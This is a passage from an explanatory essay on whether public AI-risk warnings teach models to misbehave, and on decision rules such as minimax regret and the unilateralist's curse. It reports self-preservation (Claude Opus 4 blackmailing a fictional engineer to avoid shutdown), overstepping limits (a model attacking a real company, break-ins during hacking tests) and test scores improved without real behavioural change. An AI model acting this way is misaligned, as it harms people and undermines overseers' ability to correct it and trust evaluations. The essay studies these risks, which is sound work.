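- The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

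They then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, adapted from the scenario *AI 2027*, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it loyal to its own. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

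| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for the charge, because removing ordinary discussion of AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. But the filter also removed news, fiction and neutral discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

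The third row is weak evidence. The added stories raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51 per cent hardly shows a preference for misbehaving. After further training as a chatbot, this version made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already seen. But they found a lasting increase when they added the bad examples in some other ways, so the order in which a model reads its training text may matter.

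The good examples had a much larger effect, and it persisted after the chatbot training. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The drawback was that average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

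The models were small, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting as an agent for several days with access to real computers. The experiment shows that text about AI can influence a model's choices, but it gives no reliable estimate of the effect on a frontier model.

Anthropic believes it has seen the effect in its own products. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* support only part of this explanation, suggesting that the behaviour came from pretraining and that the company's later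 training had failed to remove it. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. But this doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because the experiments didn't test whether removing those stories would stop it. Anthropic's researchers themselves put much of the blame on science fiction, as *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports.

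Even if public warnings do teach models to misbehave, silence would be a poor remedy. Withholding a warning would remove only a tiny part of a model's training data, and novels and films about murderous robots would remain. Developers can easily add good examples to the data, as OpenAI says it is now doing. They can also filter out the few documents that might help a model misbehave. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it is being monitored.

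### What warnings have achieved

Governments responded to the warnings of 2023, though the warnings did not bring about a pause. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The British government announced a summit on AI safety a week later. At the summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded the institute now called AISI.

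ChatGPT had already made AI an urgent subject for politicians, so some of this would have happened anyway. But without the warnings, a summit held that autumn might well have been about jobs or copyright. Some of the gains were short-lived. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

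Warnings based on tests have also led to better training. Anthropic says that since it published its blackmail results and changed its training methods, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score on that test. But Opus 4.7, a later model, still attacked a company that it had identified as real. Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very like the test improved its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Publishing a test can therefore make it less useful, unless developers keep other tests out of the training data.

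The break-ins of 2026 may have persuaded more people than any open letter. OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. One of the outside investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last one we get. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to trace such incidents back to the training that caused them. That would require companies to disclose far more than Meta has. Because disclosure is embarrassing, a legal duty to disclose would be more reliable than voluntary disclosure.

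## How can anyone choose when every strategy might backfire?

A government that could pause AI development, back a national project or offer its rivals an agreement has to choose before it knows which future it faces. The break-even rule compares one strategy with doing nothing, so it can't rank several strategies across several futures. Some people also doubt that anyone can estimate the numbers well enough to tell whether a strategy helps or harms on average.

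### Actions that could go either way

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks that almost any work on AI could do harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, Rob Wiblin asked him about protecting models against sabotage. Even this could backfire, because countries that fear someone has tampered with their AI may hesitate to put it in charge of their armies, and better protection would remove that fear. Karnofsky answered that frightened countries might go ahead anyway, in which case protection would help, but he admitted that he didn't really know.

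He gave other examples. A technique that keeps AI under control also helps whoever controls the AI, including someone who wants to seize power. Nearly every policy either centralises power or disperses it, and he worries about both. A researcher may do excellent safety work but annoy one important person, and the annoyance may matter more than the work.

Wiblin suggested that if work on security or alignment made any difference, it was perhaps 60 per cent likely to look beneficial a few decades later. Karnofsky thought such odds were more reasonable for narrower goals. For work meant to improve humanity's whole future, he thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly favourable.

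The field as a whole can still be worthwhile even if each project is only slightly more likely to do good than harm, because independent errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 projects each had a 51 per cent chance of doing good, and their effects were independent and equally large, the good projects would outnumber the bad ones about 98 per cent of the time. But AI safety projects often succeed or fail for the same reason. If a pause does harm because a rival carries on, everyone who campaigned for the pause has contributed to that harm.

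Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected some of Karnofsky's remarks in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can justify even a figure like 51 per cent. He thinks that calling a strategy good or bad on average requires an arbitrary choice about how to weigh its opposing effects, some of which nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for its total effect on everyone, you need grounds to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence, would rate it higher.
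2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse, partly because many possibilities haven't occurred to anyone.

If all three are true, nobody has a reason of this kind to prefer any action to any other. Being unable to compare two actions is different from thinking they are equally good. Someone who thinks a pause and a treaty are exactly equal should take whichever comes with a small bonus, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to after the bonus. DiGiovanni thinks people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. In *AMA* (2026), he says the problem exists mostly because the relevant theory is undeveloped, which leaves room for progress.

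### Are rough judgments good enough?

In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* invited objections to this argument. One common reply is that people make useful forecasts about wars and elections without listing every possibility, so a rough judgment about AI should also be better than none. DiGiovanni accepts that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence in favour of such judgments. But he thinks the judgments may also reflect biases, such as favouring the possibilities that occur to us, and he sees no clear way to weigh that evidence against the biases.

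The record of AI forecasts only modestly supports the reply. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, describes a 2019 forecasting tournament in which predictions on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, skilled forecasters and AI experts argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI and still disagreed.

Another reply is that people have to choose something anyway. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points out that doing nothing is also a choice, though one with a smaller direct effect. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give people a reason to prefer either option. But his argument applies to inaction as much as to action, so it doesn't support leaving AI development alone. A critic who accepts that nobody can tell whether a pause would do more good than harm can't also claim that it would backfire on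 average.

The best reply is that we have much stronger evidence for some effects than for others. For example, better isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. DiGiovanni himself trusts intuitive comparisons when people understand how an action works and have seen it succeed in similar situations. But he thinks neither condition holds for effects on humanity's long-term future. He also thinks anyone who sets aside the effects they can't judge should arguably work on near-term problems instead.

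He also argues that people trying to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* asks for a case in which someone was confident that an action was good, learned something, and became just as confident that it was bad. Its author doubts that early warnings about AI qualify, because most of the people who gave them were probably already unsure. Those warnings helped DeepMind, which shows that good intentions can have unwelcome effects, but not that confident estimates often reverse.

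DiGiovanni's argument is therefore strongest against claims about everything that will ever happen. A minister may ask a narrower question, such as whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely in the next 20 years. Even then, the answer can depend on something nobody has measured, such as how much more dangerous AI development becomes when it goes faster. A sensible response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and to check whether the choice stays the same across the range.

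### Three strategies in three futures

The table gives an invented example. Each strategy's score is relative to doing nothing, which scores 0 in every future. Under the conditional agreement, each side holds back only while the other does.

| Strategy | Cooperation possible | Careless rival close | Slow progress | Average at 50%, 30%, 20% | Average at 40%, 40%, 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
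| Pause | 10 | −8 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Seek a lead | −6 | 6 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 16 |
| Conditional agreement | 5 | −1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The usual rule is to choose the strategy with the highest expected value, which is its average score weighted by the probability of each future. If cooperation is 50 per cent likely, a careless rival 30 per cent and slow progress 20 per cent, the pause is best. If cooperation and a careless rival are each 40 per cent likely instead, the agreement is best. As long as slow progress stays at 20 per cent, the pause is best when cooperation is more than 45 per cent likely, the agreement when it is between 30 and 45 per cent, and seeking a lead when it is below 30 per cent.

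Expected value uses all the information in the table, but it doesn't account for how reliable the probabilities are. A guess of 46 per cent leads to the same recommendation as a careful estimate of 46 per cent. Expected value also treats a certain gain of 1 as equal to an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8, unless the scores already reflect how much worse a large loss is.

Someone who can say only that the probability of cooperation is between 40 and 50 per cent could use the maximality rule, which permits any option that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range. It permits both the pause and the agreement but rules out seeking a lead, because the agreement is better throughout that range. If the range is 20 to 60 per cent, the rule permits all three strategies. It still rules out doing nothing, because the agreement's average is above zero at every probability in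 the range. But if the agreement lost 2 points with a careless rival instead of 1, its average would fall below zero at the lower end of the range, and the rule would permit doing nothing too.

Maximality avoids false precision but may give little guidance. *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, argues that this rule, together with deep uncertainty about indirect effects, conflicts with many priorities proposed by people trying to do the most good.

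Minimax regret chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a strategy's score and the best score available in the same future. With a careless rival close, the pause scores −8 while seeking a lead scores 6, so the pause has a regret of 14. Here the rule chooses the agreement. Because it ignores probabilities, it would make the same choice if a careless rival had only a 1 per cent chance of being close, although the pause would then be far better on average.

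The rule's recommendation can also depend on an option it rejects. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme that scores −20, 20 and −5 in the three futures. The programme's largest regret is 30, so the rule rejects it. But its score of 20 in the future where a careless rival is close raises the agreement's largest regret to 21, while the largest regret from seeking a lead stays at 16. The rule now recommends seeking a lead, although the original strategies' scores haven't changed.

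Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding a strategy that does acceptably well across many futures. Analysts test a proposed strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it to make those failures less serious. American water planners have used the method for the Colorado River. If a government in the example refused any score below −2, it would rule out the pause and seeking a lead but keep the agreement. Analysts would then look for what might make the agreement fail, such as a rival that signs and cheats.

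The method works better for improving strategies than for choosing between them. It provides no basis for setting the limit at −2, and when the bad future is unlikely, a strict limit can rule out a strategy that is much better on average. If cooperation is 70 per cent likely and a careless rival only 10 per cent, the pause averages 6.4 and the agreement 3.4, so rejecting the pause lowers the average by 3 points.

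All these rules also depend on a good list of futures. Convergence Analysis explains that the number of possible combinations of features soon becomes unmanageable. Kilian and others used 14 features, such as who leads in AI and how quickly it improves, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the quality of the scenarios depends on the quality of the forecasts. Studying each feature separately is easier but can mislead. For example, slow progress may seem safer in general, but if AI turned out to be easy to align, people might prefer faster progress so they could have its benefits sooner.

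### Learning before committing

When estimates are this uncertain, it helps to take steps that are easy to reverse. A company can end a six-week training delay whenever it likes, but it can't recall published weights. Waiting can remove options too, since a leader that pauses for a year may lose its lead. Reversibility also helps only if someone will reconsider the decision for good reasons, but Karnofsky doubts that governments can be relied on to do that.

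Governments and companies can therefore decide in advance what would make them change course. A pause might end, for example, if inspectors found that a rival had started a training run above an agreed size. Suppose this trigger reduced the loss that a careless rival causes in the example from 8 points to 3. The pause would then be better than the agreement if the chance of cooperation were above 20 per cent, down from 45 per cent without the trigger.

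But a trigger can also go off by mistake. If it ended half of the pauses that would have led to cooperation, and those pauses achieved nothing, the pause would average 5 points in that future instead of 10. With a 40 per cent chance of cooperation, the pause would average 1.0 overall, the same as without a trigger.

A good trigger depends on something people can observe early and can't easily dispute later. It also needs somebody with the authority and duty to act on it, or people may dismiss it, as OpenAI's staff dismissed their early alert. Companies can also withdraw a trigger, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Outside inspectors or a law would make it harder for companies to abandon such a promise just when keeping it would hurt their business.

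Another approach is to combine strategies so that one limits the harm another could do. Controls on chipmaking equipment may lengthen a lead in AI, which would make a short pause less risky. Faster software updates make it less dangerous to publish a model that can find security flaws. But some strategies conflict. For example, a government that openly seeks dominance will struggle to convince rivals that it wants an agreement. Different groups can still prepare for different futures, as long as their work doesn't all depend on the same assumption.

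Research can help most when it settles the fact that determines whether a strategy helps or harms. In the example, suppose cooperation and a careless rival are each 40 per cent likely. Without more information, the best average a government can achieve is 1.6. If a study revealed which future was coming, the government could pause if cooperation was possible or progress was slow, and seek a lead if a careless rival was close. The average would then rise to 6.6.

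An imperfect study would also be valuable. If it correctly distinguished cooperation from a careless rival four times out of five, and gave either answer equally often when progress was slow, acting on its result would raise the average to 4.0. The government would then pause or seek a lead, depending on the result, and would never choose the agreement. In the example, the agreement is a compromise that is useful mainly while nobody knows which future is coming.

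Real studies rarely settle so much. Learning how Chinese developers respond to an American slowdown would help show whether a pause gives them the lead, but not how productive safety research would be during it. DiGiovanni's concern applies here too, because answering one question may not show whether a strategy helps or harms overall if other questions matter as much. Researchers should therefore work out which answers would change the decision before collecting evidence. Small trials, such as a short pause with inspections, could answer some of these questions while giving up little.

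### When one optimist is enough

Even careful people can produce a bad result if any one of them can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people judge whether an action is worthwhile, some will overestimate its value. If one person can carry it out, the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

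Suppose that publishing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each developer able to publish it makes an honest estimate of the effect. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. Even if none of them is reckless, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

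The unilateralist's curse is most serious for actions that a single person or company can take and nobody can undo, such as publishing weights. It applies less to an industry-wide pause, because no company can bring one about alone. Founding an AI company falls in between, because the founder can shut it down later but can't take back what rivals have learned from it.

Bostrom and his colleagues favour giving weight to what others in the same position would decide. In the example, if the five developers published only when at least three approved, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent. A vote helps much less when everyone shares the same mistake, as members of a small research community may. It can also overrule the one person who knows something the others don't. She should tell them what she knows before acting alone, unless a delay would cause serious harm.

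Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If an agreement would do 1 unit of good and all five developers had to approve it, the same errors would block it 58 per cent of the time. A majority rule is therefore often safer than letting any one developer act alone or veto an agreement, though it can't bind a country that won't accept the vote.

### When caution costs too much

Caution can also destroy the benefit of a commitment. Rivals have little reason to hold back in response to a pause that its leader can end at any time. A trigger for ending the pause reduces the damage if rivals press ahead, but an easy way out may also make them less likely to hold back.

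Suppose that, in the example, cooperation is 40 per cent likely with the flexible pause, and that its trigger works perfectly, limiting the loss from a careless rival to 3 points. The flexible pause then averages 3.0 points. A firm pause still loses 8 points with a careless rival, so it is better only if firmness raises the chance of cooperation above about 51 per cent. Public commitments and inspections might achieve that with a rival that wants to cooperate but fears being cheated, but they would achieve much less with one that wants to win regardless. A flexible pause can keep most of the commitment if its trigger ends the pause only after serious cheating, but almost none if the leader can restart whenever it feels uneasy.

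Some compromises fail because they are too weak to bring the benefits of either option. Export controls could have the drawbacks of both selling chips and refusing to sell them if they let a rival buy enough to keep up but still lead it to build its own factories. Similarly, if a limit on training covers only half the leading companies, staff and investment may move to the other half.

Splitting effort equally between two opposed strategies can be worse than choosing a third. If half a pause and half a bid for the lead each had half the effect of the full strategy, the mixture would score 2 if cooperation is possible, −1 if a careless rival is close and 0 if progress is slow. The conditional agreement scores 5 in the first future and the same as the mixture in the other two, so a government torn between pausing and seeking a lead should prefer the agreement to half of each, however likely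 it thinks each future is.
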